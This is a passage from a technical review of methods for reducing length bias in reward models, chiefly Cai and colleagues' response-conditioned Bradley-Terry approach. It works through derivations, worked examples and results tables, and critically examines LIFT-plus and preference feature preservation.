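Another test shows that the number in the prompt did have some influence. Cai and colleagues took pairs in which the chosen response was shorter and raised an upper length limit in eight steps, from below both responses' lengths to above both. The chosen response's lead should grow when only that response meets the limit, then return to its original size once both do. With LIFT-plus, the lead grew and shrank but settled at a different level from where it began, so the limit affected the comparison even when it didn't favor either response.

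### Why the limit crowds out quality

Cai and colleagues blame the format of the comparison. The two responses differ both in quality and in whether they meet the limit, and the limit is easier to learn. A simplified score shows how this could happen. Let k be the bonus for meeting the limit:

r(x with limit, y) = q(x, y) + k if y meets the limit, and q(x, y) if it does not

Suppose the chosen response leads by 1 on quality and the reward model has already learned a bonus of k = 4. On a plain pair, the lead is 1, and training pushes it up with a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27. On a pair with the order kept, the lead is 1 + 4 = 5, so the weight is only σ(−5), or 0.007. The model learns almost nothing more about quality from that pair because the bonus already accounts for the label.

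With the order reversed, the rejected response leads by 4 − 1 = 3, and the weight is 0.05. Training can increase this lead by raising k further or by shrinking the quality difference, so the pair pushes the quality difference in the wrong direction. The results loosely fit this account. Pairs that kept their order never changed accuracy on quality by more than 2.5 points. Reversed pairs lowered it by nearly 8 points on one model but raised it by 4.5 on another, which the account doesn't explain.

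The training curves offer some further evidence that the two skills compete. In the reversed variant, accuracy on length rose quickly, while accuracy on quality improved slowly and then declined once accuracy on length had peaked, though ordinary overfitting could produce a similar decline. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by contrast, accuracy on length dropped sharply after about 60 steps and accuracy on quality began to rise, ending at 67.6% and 68.9%. The ordinary reward model scored 58.0% on quality. Cai and colleagues treat this as an isolated case that they cannot yet explain, but it also suggests competition between the two skills.

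The loss of accuracy was clearer with different training data. With pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, LIFT-plus lowered accuracy on quality by about five points for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and by less than one for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. A similar method for format requirements, tested on multiple-choice questions, lowered accuracy by four points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by less than one for the other two models. As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), which compares two prompts for the same response so that differences between responses cannot obscure the effect of the length limit.

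### Very short answers after DPO

LIFT-plus did much more damage when Cai and colleagues used it to train language models with DPO. They tested the models on AlpacaEval instructions with no length limit, with upper limits averaging 180 words, and with the same numbers as lower limits. The table gives the mean length in words and the share of responses that GPT-4o judged better than those of the model before preference training. Ties don't count as wins.

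| Starting model | No limit | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 184, 31.7% | 107, 1.4% | 550, 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196, 25.7% | 24, 3.0% | 303, 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 158, 40.2% | 6.6, 0.3% | 664, 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 154, 47.9% | 35, 1.0% | 413, 33.7% |

Under an upper limit, Llama-3.1-8B-Base averaged 6.6 words. It obeyed the limit 98.75% of the time and almost never gave the better answer. Ordinary DPO, which often broke the limits, won between 32% and 44% of the same comparisons. Under a lower limit, the two base models overshot, writing more than 500 words.

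Preference pairs allow this collapse. With a limit of 140 words, the label ranks a 100-word response above a 180-word one, but not above a 10-word one. A policy that has learned to write less whenever the prompt contains "or less" can therefore produce responses far shorter than those in the data, much as ordinary DPO produced far longer ones in the R-DPO experiments.

The original LIFT-DPO models did not collapse, averaging between 135 and 161 words under upper limits. One possible reason is that in half of their training pairs with a length limit, both responses met the limit, and the longer one won 64% of those. Such pairs penalise a policy that always writes less when it sees a limit. LIFT-plus as defined also includes such pairs, but the reward-model variants left them out, and it is unclear whether the DPO runs included them. The original researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts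 to decide when to stop training, which would have helped them avoid a policy that had stopped answering the question.

*LIFT* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same name, describes a similar weakness in training that rewards only compliance with stated constraints. Such a reward does not measure whether the model did the task, so the paper's benchmark scores required content as well as formatting.

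### Preference feature preservation

A prompt can also state attributes that are harder to measure, such as depth or conciseness. Kim and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote the counterfactual pairs, do this in preference feature preservation (PFP). They designed it for online preference learning, in which a language model repeatedly writes new responses, receives preference labels for them and trains on the labelled responses. If the labels slightly favour the same feature in each round, the bias can build up.

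PFP describes each preference by five features, one each for style, tone, harmlessness, the user's background knowledge and informativeness. Each category has five options, which for informativeness are relevance, practicality, depth, creativity and efficiency. GPT-4o first infers which features best explain the labels on 10,000 existing pairs. Small classifiers then learn to predict the features from the prompt alone, so PFP can assign features to new prompts.

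The classifiers are right only 50% to 69% of the time and predict common features too often. Depth accounted for 65% of the informativeness labels in the original data but 82% of the predictions. PFP therefore adjusts the predicted probabilities until their average matches the original distribution, while changing them as little as possible. Suppose the classifier gives depth probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 on two prompts, and the target average is 0.65. Multiplying the odds on both prompts by about 0.43 lowers the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65 and keep depth more likely on the first prompt.

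For each request, PFP has GPT-4o turn the assigned features into two system prompts, which are short sets of instructions placed before the user's request. The model answers once under each, because a single prompt made the two responses too similar to compare. PFP labels the response with the higher implicit DPO reward, computed from the model itself, as preferred. It then trains the model with DPO on the pair and one of the system prompts.

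Kim and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. They compared PFP with iterative DPO, which gets its labels from an external reward model, and with versions of iterative DPO that add a length penalty or R-DPO's loss.

| Method | Characters before the four rounds | Characters after | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,409 | 1,709 | 13.1% |
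| Iterative DPO, length penalty | 1,409 | 1,689 | 12.2% |
| Iterative DPO, R-DPO | 1,409 | 1,613 | 13.1% |
| PFP | 1,135 | 1,187 | 15.2% |

PFP's responses were the shortest and grew by 52 characters, compared with 204 under R-DPO. Part of this advantage came from the initial DPO training, which already included system prompts and had produced shorter responses. The methods also used different sources of labels. PFP used the implicit reward, but this doesn't explain why its responses stayed short. SPA, the method PFP builds on, also uses the implicit reward but has no feature prompts, and its responses reached 2,412 characters.

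The length penalty and R-DPO may have done badly because of how the researchers tuned them. They tried three strengths for the penalty and two for R-DPO, and chose among these settings after a single round. By then, iterative DPO without a correction had lengthened responses by only nine characters, so neither method had much growth to prevent. The stronger R-DPO setting produced longer responses than no correction.

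Preserving the distribution of features did not explain the short responses. When Kim and colleagues assigned features at random, responses averaged 1,211 characters, almost the same as with the full method. Using the classifiers without the adjustment gave 1,226. Careful assignment mattered more for quality. The length-controlled win rate was 11.6% with random features, 12.5% with unadjusted predictions and 15.2% with the full method, although the 15.2% came from the best of three runs, which averaged 14.6%.

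## Holding the response fixed and comparing prompts

Rc-BT compares two prompts for the same response, so the response's accuracy, style and length are the same on both sides, and the comparison depends on the length limit. This prevents limits from outweighing quality, but the new comparisons do not directly reduce length bias.

### The two kinds of pair

Cai and colleagues start from an ordinary preference pair and build two new pairs from it.

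- The first uses the chosen response. They add a limit that y_c violates, which gives the prompt x_v, and label the plain prompt as the better match. So (x, y_c) should score above (x_v, y_c).
- The second uses the rejected response. They add a limit that y_r satisfies, which gives the prompt x_s, and label the limited prompt as the better match. So (x_s, y_r) should score above (x, y_r).

The usual Bradley-Terry rule turns the scores into probabilities:

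P(x ≻ x_v | y_c) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x_v, y_c))

P(x_s ≻ x | y_r) = σ(r(x_s, y_r) − r(x, y_r))

The response now stands to the right of the bar, where the ordinary model has the prompt, which explains the name "response-conditioned". The loss combines the two kinds:

L_Rc(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x_v, y_c))] − λ·E[log σ(r(x_s, y_r) − r(x, y_r))]

The weight λ sets how much the second kind of new pair counts relative to the first, and Cai and colleagues typically set it to 1. The reward model keeps its usual architecture. It trains on the original and new pairs together, with the ordinary loss for the original pairs and L_Rc for the new ones. If every original pair supplies one new pair of each kind, the original pairs make up a third of the combined data.

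Building the new pairs only requires counting the words in existing responses. Cai and colleagues say the approach applies in theory to other kinds of instruction. The simplest candidates are requirements a program can check, such as format.

### A worked example

Suppose the chosen response y_c has 200 words, the rejected response y_r has 120, and the limit is "150 words or less". Then y_c violates the limit and y_r satisfies it, so one prompt with this limit can serve as both x_v and x_s. The scores below are invented. The first column shows a reward model that ignores limits.

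| | Limits ignored | Limits learned |
|---|---|---|
| Score of y_c, plain prompt | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score of y_c, limit of 150 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score of y_r, plain prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score of y_r, limit of 150 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss on the original pair | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Loss on the first new pair | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Loss on the second new pair | 0.69 | 0.13 |

With λ = 1, the total loss falls from about 1.70 to 0.75. The whole reduction comes from changes in the two scores under the limited prompt, since the plain scores are unchanged.

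Unlike LIFT, Rc-BT has no training pair that ranks a rejected response above a chosen one, so learning the limits doesn't push the model's judgement of quality in the wrong direction, as LIFT's reversed pairs can. In the table, y_r scores higher than y_c under this limit, by 3.0 to 1.0, but the new pairs don't require this. If the scores were instead 1.8 for y_c and 1.2 for y_r, both new pairs would still favour the right prompt, and y_c would still score higher than y_r.

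Adding the two score differences shows what the new pairs do constrain. Write x_L for the shared limited prompt. Then

[r(x, y_c) − r(x_L, y_c)] + [r(x_L, y_r) − r(x, y_r)] = [r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)] − [r(x_L, y_c) − r(x_L, y_r)]

The right-hand side is the chosen response's lead on the plain prompt minus its lead under the limit. In the example, both sides equal 3. The new pairs therefore train the model to shift the lead when the prompt includes the limit. Only the original pairs train the size of the lead on the plain prompt, which is where length bias causes harm.

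### A length bonus cancels

Suppose the score contains a length bonus g, of any shape:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(|y|)

The difference in the first kind of pair is then

r(x, y_c) − r(x_v, y_c) = q(x, y_c) + g(|y_c|) − q(x_v, y_c) − g(|y_c|) = q(x, y_c) − q(x_v, y_c)

and the bonus has gone. It disappears from the second kind in the same way, because y_r is equally long under both prompts. The value of L_Rc is the same for every g, including g = 0.

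In the example, a bonus of 0.01 per word adds 2.0 to both scores of the chosen response and 1.2 to both scores of the rejected one. The losses on the new pairs stay at 0.31 and 0.13, but the chosen response's lead on the plain prompt grows from 1.0 to 1.8, and the loss on the original pair falls from 0.31 to 0.15. So training on the original pairs still encourages the bonus, and training on the new pairs doesn't change it.

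| Part of the score | Original pairs | Fixed-response pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the prompt alone | Cancels | Counts |
| Depends on the response alone, such as a length bonus | Counts | Cancels |
| Depends on whether the response meets a stated limit | Doesn't arise | Counts |

More data of the same kind would not help. Take any set of scores on plain prompts, biased or not, and define the scores on limited prompts by

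r(x with limit, y) = r(x, y) + K if y meets the limit, and r(x, y) − K if it does not

Every new pair then has a score difference of K and a loss of log(1 + e^(−K)), which is 0.007 for K = 5 and approaches zero as K grows. A sufficiently flexible reward model can therefore fit the new pairs almost perfectly and still have the same plain scores that the ordinary loss produces, including the length bonus.

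This is a derivation from the published equations, not an experimental finding, and it applies only to the best possible fit, which real networks don't reach. If Rc-BT reduces length bias, the reduction has to come from the representations the network shares between plain and limited prompts, and from stopping training after a finite number of steps.

### How training might still reduce the bias

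Cai and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that earlier methods treat a model's sensitivity to length as harmful and try to suppress it, whereas they want to make it explicit. They take an ordinary reward model's failure to apply word limits as a sign that it lacks a clear perception of length. Comparing a prompt with versions that add a word limit is supposed to teach the model to perceive length explicitly, which then displaces the implicit bias.

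The cancellation doesn't refute this account, but nothing in the loss makes a model give up its length bonus when it learns to follow the limits. The model in the construction with K follows every limit and keeps its whole bonus. LIFT-plus also counts against the simplest version of the explanation, because its reward models learned the limits without generally getting better at judging quality. If Rc-BT does better, the reason must be something about the fixed-response format.

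The way these pairs change the network's weights offers some candidates. Write the score as a final linear layer applied to the network's internal features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). A pair of the first kind moves w in the direction

φ(x, y_c) − φ(x_v, y_c)

Training changes the weights only of features that depend on both the response and the limit, because a feature that depends on response length alone has the same value under both prompts. But training also changes the layers underneath, and may convert a feature for raw length into one for length relative to the number in the prompt. On a plain prompt, which contains no number, the converted feature might contribute little to the score. That would be a concrete version of the displacement Cai and colleagues describe.

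The new pairs could instead strengthen the length bonus on plain prompts, because the bonus cancels only if it is the same with and without a limit. Suppose the network gives a bonus of a points per word on plain prompts alone. This raises the score difference in the first kind of pair by a·|y_c| and lowers it in the second by a·|y_r|. Early in training, when the model still ignores limits and both kinds carry the same weight, the net push on a is proportional to |y_c| − |y_r|. The chosen response is usually longer in this dataset, so the new pairs would usually push a upward at this stage, as the original pairs do.

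Another possible explanation is that the new pairs force the score to depend on the prompt, which had little effect on the ordinary reward models' scores. If the score doesn't depend on the prompt, the difference is zero on every fixed-response pair and the loss can't fall below 0.69. But the request is the same in both prompts, so the pairs only require the model to use the sentence that states the limit. Any greater sensitivity to the request would be a side effect.

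The amount of training also matters. The published data split implies only about 2,300 original pairs, and the training curves run for a few hundred steps at most. With so little training, the result depends heavily on which features the network learns first, and adding two new kinds of pair changes which features those are. Neither these arguments nor the equations establish whether length bias will shrink or grow, so evidence that Rc-BT reduces it has to come from tests.

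### Comparing scores across prompts

The two kinds of pair assume that a given response should score highest under a prompt whose limit it satisfies, lower under the plain prompt, and lowest under a prompt whose limit it violates. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not determine any such order, so the new pairs add information that the original data lack.

Statisticians describe this with a comparison graph, in which the items are points and each observed comparison joins two of them. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, defines identifiability relative to this graph. Once a suitable constraint has fixed the overall level, the model is identifiable if the graph is connected. Here an item is a prompt together with a response, and one original pair with its two new pairs forms a chain:

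(x_v, y_c) — (x, y_c) — (x, y_r) — (x_s, y_r)

The middle link is the annotator's preference, and the outer links are the new comparisons. Only the outer links relate the limited prompts to the plain one in the data. Chains that start from different requests are still unconnected, so the labels don't determine whether an answer about routers fits its request better than a recipe fits its own.

The new labels give the direction of each difference but not its size. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) makes this point about binary choices in general. If someone prefers apples to oranges and bananas to grapes, those choices don't show which preference is stronger. When annotators disagree, the share who choose each response gives the Bradley-Terry model some information about strength. A rule based on word counts labels the same comparison the same way every time, so widening the reward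 gap in the labeled direction always improves the likelihood. With a limit of 150 words, the rule also gives the same label to a response of 151 words and one of 400.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also proposes comparing across prompts, but for a different reason. It argues that annotators label these pairs more accurately because the differences in quality are larger on average and so easier to judge. Rc-BT gains nothing from this, since counting words is already reliable, and its weakness is that the order it assumes may be wrong.

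The lower half of the order is easy to accept, because a 200-word answer that does all the plain request asks fails part of a request that also sets a 150-word limit. The upper half is less obvious. Cai and colleagues reason that a response that meets both the request and the limit should score higher than the same response to the request alone, which amounts to giving credit for each requirement met. But one could reasonably give the response the same score in both cases, since a complete 120-word explanation of how to reset a router fully answers the request with or without the limit.

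The order is easier to defend if the score measures how strongly a response is evidence for one prompt over another. Suppose a language model answers the plain request in 150 words or fewer 40% of the time, and when the prompt adds a 150-word limit, it writes only those shorter responses, in the same proportions as before. Each of them is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable under the limited prompt as under the plain one. A 200-word response is impossible with the limit. A response within the limit is therefore evidence for the limited prompt and a longer one is evidence against it, which is the order Cai and colleagues assume.

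The training label is the same whether the length limit is loose or tight. But if the limit were 1,000 words and 99% of ordinary responses already met it, each of those responses would be only 1.01 times as probable with the limit in the prompt as without it, so meeting the limit should hardly raise the score.

Reward models are rarely used to compare scores across prompts. Picking the best of several drafts and training a policy both depend on how responses to the same prompt compare. The assumed order across prompts matters because it implies an order among those responses. If two responses score equally on the plain request and only one meets the limit, adding the limit should raise that response's score and lower the other's, so the one that complies scores higher.

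When the two responses score unequally on the plain request, the effect of the limit has to exceed the gap to change which response wins. In the worked example, the chosen response starts 1 point ahead, so the two effects of the limit must add up to more than 1 before the shorter response wins. A length bonus of 0.01 per word would raise that threshold to 1.8. Any length bias that survives training therefore makes it harder for a response to win by meeting an upper limit.

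### Why both kinds of pair are needed

Suppose a developer trained only on pairs of the first kind. The limited prompt loses every one of these comparisons, so the model can fit them all by taking k points off the score whenever the prompt contains a limit:

r(x with any limit, y) = r(x, y) − k

If the response breaks the length limit in every training pair, the reward model can learn to lower the score whenever a prompt contains a limit, without counting words. This deduction depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the model compares two responses to the same prompt, and the model is no better than before at telling which of them meets the limit. If the response meets the limit in every pair, the model can instead learn to raise the score for any limit, and this increase cancels in the same way.

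Using both kinds makes this shortcut useless. The fixed deduction gives a score difference of k on the first kind and −k on the second. With λ = 1, the combined loss is

log(1 + e^(−k)) + log(1 + e^k)

which is lowest at k = 0, where it equals 1.39, the loss of a model that ignores limits. With k = 2, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, for a total of 2.25. To do better than 1.39, the model has to lower some scores and raise others, according to the response.

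The balance between the two kinds depends on λ. The best fixed deduction is k = −log λ, so with λ = 0.5 the model would do slightly better by subtracting 0.69 points for every limit. Setting λ to 1 removes that advantage. Cai and colleagues found the predicted failure when they trained reward models on one kind at a time. In models trained only on the first kind, adding a limit lowered the score even when the response satisfied it, and the models did no better than chance at picking the response that met a limit.

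The model could also learn a shortcut from the wording of the limits. If every violated limit used "or less" and every satisfied one used "or more", the model could rely on those words. It could also rely on the number, for instance by lowering the score whenever an upper limit is small. Placing the same limit between the two lengths, as in the worked example, prevents both, because x_v and x_s are then the same text and the model can tell the two cases apart only from the response.

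Even then, the responses differ in more than length. The first kind of pair always contains a response that annotators chose, and the second contains one they rejected. A model could therefore fit both kinds by moving every score towards the middle whenever the prompt contains a limit, without checking whether the response complies. For example, if the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores −2 without the limit, halving both scores when the limit is added gives a difference of 1 in each new pair, in the right direction.

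This shortcut follows from how the pairs are built, and training encourages the model to use anything that helps it recognise a chosen response. That could improve its judgement of quality, but it could equally reinforce length bias, since chosen responses tend to be longer. The shortcut is unlikely to be the main thing the models learn. In Cai and colleagues' length test, both responses are rewrites of the same chosen response, so a model relying on the shortcut would score near chance, and the models trained on both kinds of pairs scored far higher. A developer could remove the shortcut by adding pairs with the roles exchanged, in which the chosen response satisfies a limit and the rejected response violates one.

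## How the response-conditioned reward model performed

Rc-RM, the reward model trained with the response-conditioned loss, picked the better response 70% to 73% of the time on a test where length gives no advantage. Ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data did so 54% to 61% of the time. Rc-RM also learned to apply word limits. It outperformed ordinary reward models with every model and dataset that Cai and colleagues tried, though the size of the gain varied widely. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments.

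### The quality test and the length test

For the quality test, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each held-out OpenAssistant pair twice, once making the chosen response shorter than the rejected one and once making it longer. Always picking the longer response therefore gives 50% accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote both responses, so a reward model can't use its style to tell which one annotators chose.

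To check the labels, the researchers gave 20 volunteers ten randomly sampled pairs each and told them to ignore length and format. The volunteers agreed with the labels in 181 of 200 judgements (90.5%). Most of the labels are therefore sound, but a reward model that matched the volunteers' judgements exactly would score only about 90%. The check doesn't show that the short and long versions of a response have the same content. If GPT-4o dropped a minor point to shorten the chosen response, a volunteer could still prefer it.

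The length test uses equivalent responses, only one of which meets the word limit in the prompt.

A better result on the quality test can come from a weaker length bias or from better judgement of everything else. Let d be the chosen response's lead in reward, leaving out the effect of length, and let b be the bonus for being the longer response. The chosen response leads by d − b in the version where it is shorter and by d + b in the version where it is longer. Suppose d is 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for four pairs, and b is 1.5.

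| Reward model | Chosen shorter | Chosen longer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Length bonus removed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bonus kept, d for the second pair raised to 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The combined figure is the same in the last two rows, although only one of these models no longer has a length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* avoids this ambiguity by reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Cai and colleagues' main table gives only the combined figure.

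### Accuracy on quality

The researchers trained Rc-RM for five passes through the combined original and new pairs. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with ODIN, which splits the score into a quality part and a length part. The last column below gives Rc-RM's result on the length test, and the others give accuracy on quality.

| Base model | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM | Rc-RM, length test |
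|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.14% | 56.12% | 69.55% | 86.22% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.75% | 63.56% | 71.47% | 84.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.26% | 60.90% | 70.74% | 88.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.31% | 67.55% | 73.07% | 92.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.04% | 60.37% | 70.51% | 88.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.59% | 60.90% | 72.44% | 93.27% |

Rc-RM's lead over the ordinary model ranges from 10 to 17 points, and its lead over ODIN from 5.5 to 13. With a few hundred test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.5 points if their errors are treated as independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain any of the six gains over ordinary training. The smallest lead over ODIN, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is only about 1.6 standard errors, although Rc-RM beat ODIN on all six models.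 The table gives one figure per model and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

The percentages don't all fit a single test-set size. Accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of pairs, so a percentage with two decimals rules out most sizes. For example, 226 correct answers out of 312 make 72.44%, but no whole number out of 376 does. Five of the six Rc-RM figures fit 312 pairs, although 73.07% fits only if the researchers truncated instead of rounding. The sixth fits 376, as do all the ODIN figures and four of the figures for ordinary reward models. The other two ordinary figures fit 372. The paper doesn't give the size of the quality test or explain the discrepancy. If the models were tested on different pairs, some of the differences in accuracy may come from the choice of pairs.

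Cai and colleagues' results for two smaller models don't have this problem, since every figure fits 312 pairs.

| Base model | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | 58.97% | 61.54% | 67.95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 58.01% | 70.51% | 72.12% |

The gains over ordinary training, 9 and 14 points, are close to those in the main table. The lead over ODIN is smaller, and on the Instruct model it is five pairs out of 312.

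ODIN may also have been at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues say they generally used the settings recommended in each competing method's paper. ODIN's original experiments had 22,065 comparisons, roughly ten times as many as the original pairs here, and settings that work at that size may not suit a smaller dataset. Rc-RM trains on about three times as many pairs as the ordinary model. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain Rc-RM's gain, because LIFT-plus also adds pairs with length limits and did not consistently improve accuracy on quality.

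### Scores for one response at three lengths

The researchers tested length bias more directly by rewriting each chosen response at three lengths while keeping its meaning. A reward model without length bias should give all three about the same score. Scores from the ordinary model and LIFT-plus rose with length, ODIN's fluctuated, and Rc-RM's changed the least.

Cai and colleagues plot reward against response length for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Rc-RM has the flatter line. The slope has to be compared with the score gap between good and bad responses, because a reward model that gives every response nearly the same score also produces a flat line. However, Rc-RM was also more accurate at judging quality, which suggests that at least part of the accuracy gain came from a weaker length bonus.

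Since a length bonus cancels in the new pairs, any reduction must have come indirectly, through features that plain and length-limited prompts share. The plots don't show which features changed.

### Larger models in the conference version

The ICLR 2026 version of Cai and colleagues' paper added larger models. A summary of it on the website Paper Notes gives the following accuracies on the quality test.

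| Method | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.45% | 65.57% |
| ODIN | 55.85% | 76.22% |
| R-DA | 55.21% | 75.14% |
| Rc-RM | 63.56% | 81.70% |

R-DA appears to be the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tested. It came within about a point of ODIN on four of the five models in the summary, even though it changes only the training data.

The 14B model is more accurate than the 9B model under every method, so its stronger base model accounts for part of its result. Rc-RM still improves accuracy by 16 points over ordinary training, about as much as it did on the best of the smaller models. Using a larger model did not remove the need for a correction in earlier experiments either. When Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the 13B version of Llama 2, accuracy rose only slightly, and they concluded that model size was not the main bottleneck.

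The amount of training data may matter more. About 2,300 original pairs is very few for a reward model, and an ordinary model may rely on length because it has seen too few examples to learn subtler features. The OpenAssistant results can't show how much of Rc-RM's advantage would remain with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Does Rc-RM use the number in the limit?

On the length test, ordinary reward models score about 50%, and Rc-RM scores between 84.6% and 93.3%. Cai and colleagues report that Rc-RM scored 3 and 8 points higher than LIFT-plus on the two Qwen2.5-7B models, and 1 to 3 points lower on the other four models in the main table. So training on two prompts with the same response taught length limits about as well as training on two responses with the same prompt.

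A reward model could pass this test by reading only the word "less" or "more". The researchers' test with a gradually rising upper limit is harder to pass this way. If the chosen response has 120 words and the rejected one has 180, the eight limits are 100, 110, 120, 140, 160, 180, 190 and 200 words.

Only the chosen response complies with limits from 120 to 160 words, so its lead over the rejected response should be larger at those limits than at the lowest and highest ones. A model that responded only to the word "less" would add the same amount to the chosen response's lead at all eight limits.

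Rc-RM's lead rose and fell as it should and ended close to its starting level, unlike LIFT-plus's. Rc-RM therefore compares the response's length with the stated number, at least roughly. The published plots again cover only Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test also has no lower limits.

### Removing one kind of pair

The researchers retrained the reward model twice, each time leaving out one of the two kinds of new pair. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The figures for the two incomplete versions again come from the summary of Cai and colleagues' conference paper.

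| Training data | Quality test | Length test |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 55.59% | 49.04% |
| Original and rejected-response pairs | 58.51% | 37.18% |
| Original and chosen-response pairs | 52.13% | 33.65% |
| All pairs | 72.44% | 93.27% |

When trained with only one kind of new pair, the model judges quality about as accurately as the ordinary model, or less accurately. Accuracy therefore improves only when the training data force the model to check whether the response meets the limit, not when they merely ask it to compare prompts.

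The incomplete versions' accuracies on length, 37% and 34%, are well below chance for a test of about 300 pairs, so these models tended to prefer the response that broke the limit. Cai and colleagues describe the accuracy as around 50% and attribute it to a shortcut, a fixed change in the score whenever there is a length limit. This shortcut can't explain the preference, because it changes both responses' scores equally. Something else in the one-sided data must have caused it.

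In another experiment, the researchers kept all the chosen-response pairs and added the rejected-response pairs a tenth at a time. When few rejected-response pairs had been added, accuracy on quality was below the ordinary model's. Accuracy on length climbed quickly and began to level off once about 30% had been added, while accuracy on quality rose more gradually. Because the gain in quality continued after the model had mostly learned to apply limits, it is not just a by-product of that learning.

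### How many new pairs are needed?

Cai and colleagues also varied the total number of new pairs, always including both kinds. The table shows accuracy on quality for selected proportions.

| Share of new pairs used | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.75% | 59.31% |
| 20% | 65.69% | 64.26% |
| 40% | 67.31% | 68.12% |
| 60% | 68.77% | 70.87% |
| 80% | 70.40% | 72.52% |
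| 100% | 71.47% | 73.07% |

The paper reports that 40% of the new pairs gives about 70% of the improvement, but the figures in its table are somewhat lower. The smaller model gains 6.56 of a possible 10.72 points, or 61%, and the larger one gains 8.81 of 13.76, or 64%. Either way, the first pairs added help most, so a developer with limited computing power could use fewer new pairs and keep most of the benefit.

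The figures for the 7B model are unusually regular. If p is the share of new pairs used, all eleven published accuracies, including the five omitted from this table, match

73.07 − 13.76·(1 − p)²

to two decimal places. Accuracies measured on a few hundred pairs can change only in steps of about 0.3 points, and separately trained models would normally scatter around any smooth curve. The intermediate values may therefore come from a fitted curve. The paper presents them as experimental results and doesn't mention any smoothing. The figures for the 1.5B model are less regular, although they also rise at every step. Until the underlying results are available, the exact percentages at intermediate proportions deserve little weight.

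### Different preference data

The researchers next trained the reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) and tested it on conversations from a different source, the same OpenAssistant test sets as before.

| Base model | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM | Pairs by which Rc-RM leads ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 58.65% | 59.62% | 61.22% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.50% | 65.06% | 65.38% | 1 |
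| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.14% | 64.10% | 69.23% | 16 |

The last column assumes 312 test pairs, which is consistent with all these figures. The gains over ordinary training are 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points, compared with 10.7, 13.8 and 16.9 for the same models trained on OpenAssistant. Each difference has a standard error of more than three points, so the first two gains could easily be due to chance, as could Rc-RM's lead over ODIN on both Qwen models. Only the Llama result gives much support to Cai and colleagues' description of the improvement as significant.

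For the 7B and 8B models, the gap on the quality test was smaller after training on HH-RLHF than after training on OpenAssistant, because the ordinary models did better and Rc-RM did worse. A length correction has less to fix if ordinary training produces a better reward model. The change of domain may also have limited what Rc-RM could learn about quality. Its ability to apply word limits carried over more reliably, with accuracies of 85% to 91% on the length test.

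### Answer format

To test another attribute, format, the researchers used FormatBiasEval, a set of multiple-choice questions with formatting requirements. They treated the correct option as the chosen response and a random wrong option as the rejected one. They then built response-conditioned pairs from prompts that ask for a particular format.

A program applied a randomly selected format to one response at a time to test quality separately from format. Each question appeared once with the correct answer reformatted and once with the wrong answer reformatted, so a model gained no overall advantage by preferring formatted text. This design is cleaner than the length test because a program can change the format without altering the content, and the correct answer doesn't depend on an annotator's taste.

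| Base model | Ordinary | Rc-RM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 76.25% | 79.17% | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.42% | 89.27% | 6.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.39% | 84.24% | 4.85 |

The results suggest that the method also works for attributes other than length. But the table, like the one for length, gives only the combined accuracy, so we can't tell how much of each gain came from weaker format bias and how much from better recognition of correct answers. Format is also an easy case, because a program can check compliance and change the format at will, which it can't do for attributes such as politeness.

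### Dependence on GPT-4o and the lack of replication

GPT-4o wrote every response in the main quality and length tests. Reward models usually score responses from the assistant that a developer is training, and those may be longer or less fluent than GPT-4o's, or contain kinds of padding that GPT-4o doesn't produce. In the R-DPO experiments, the reward's dependence on length was almost invisible on the dataset's own responses but strong on those the trained policies wrote. Rc-RM's high accuracy on prepared pairs can't rule out the same problem.

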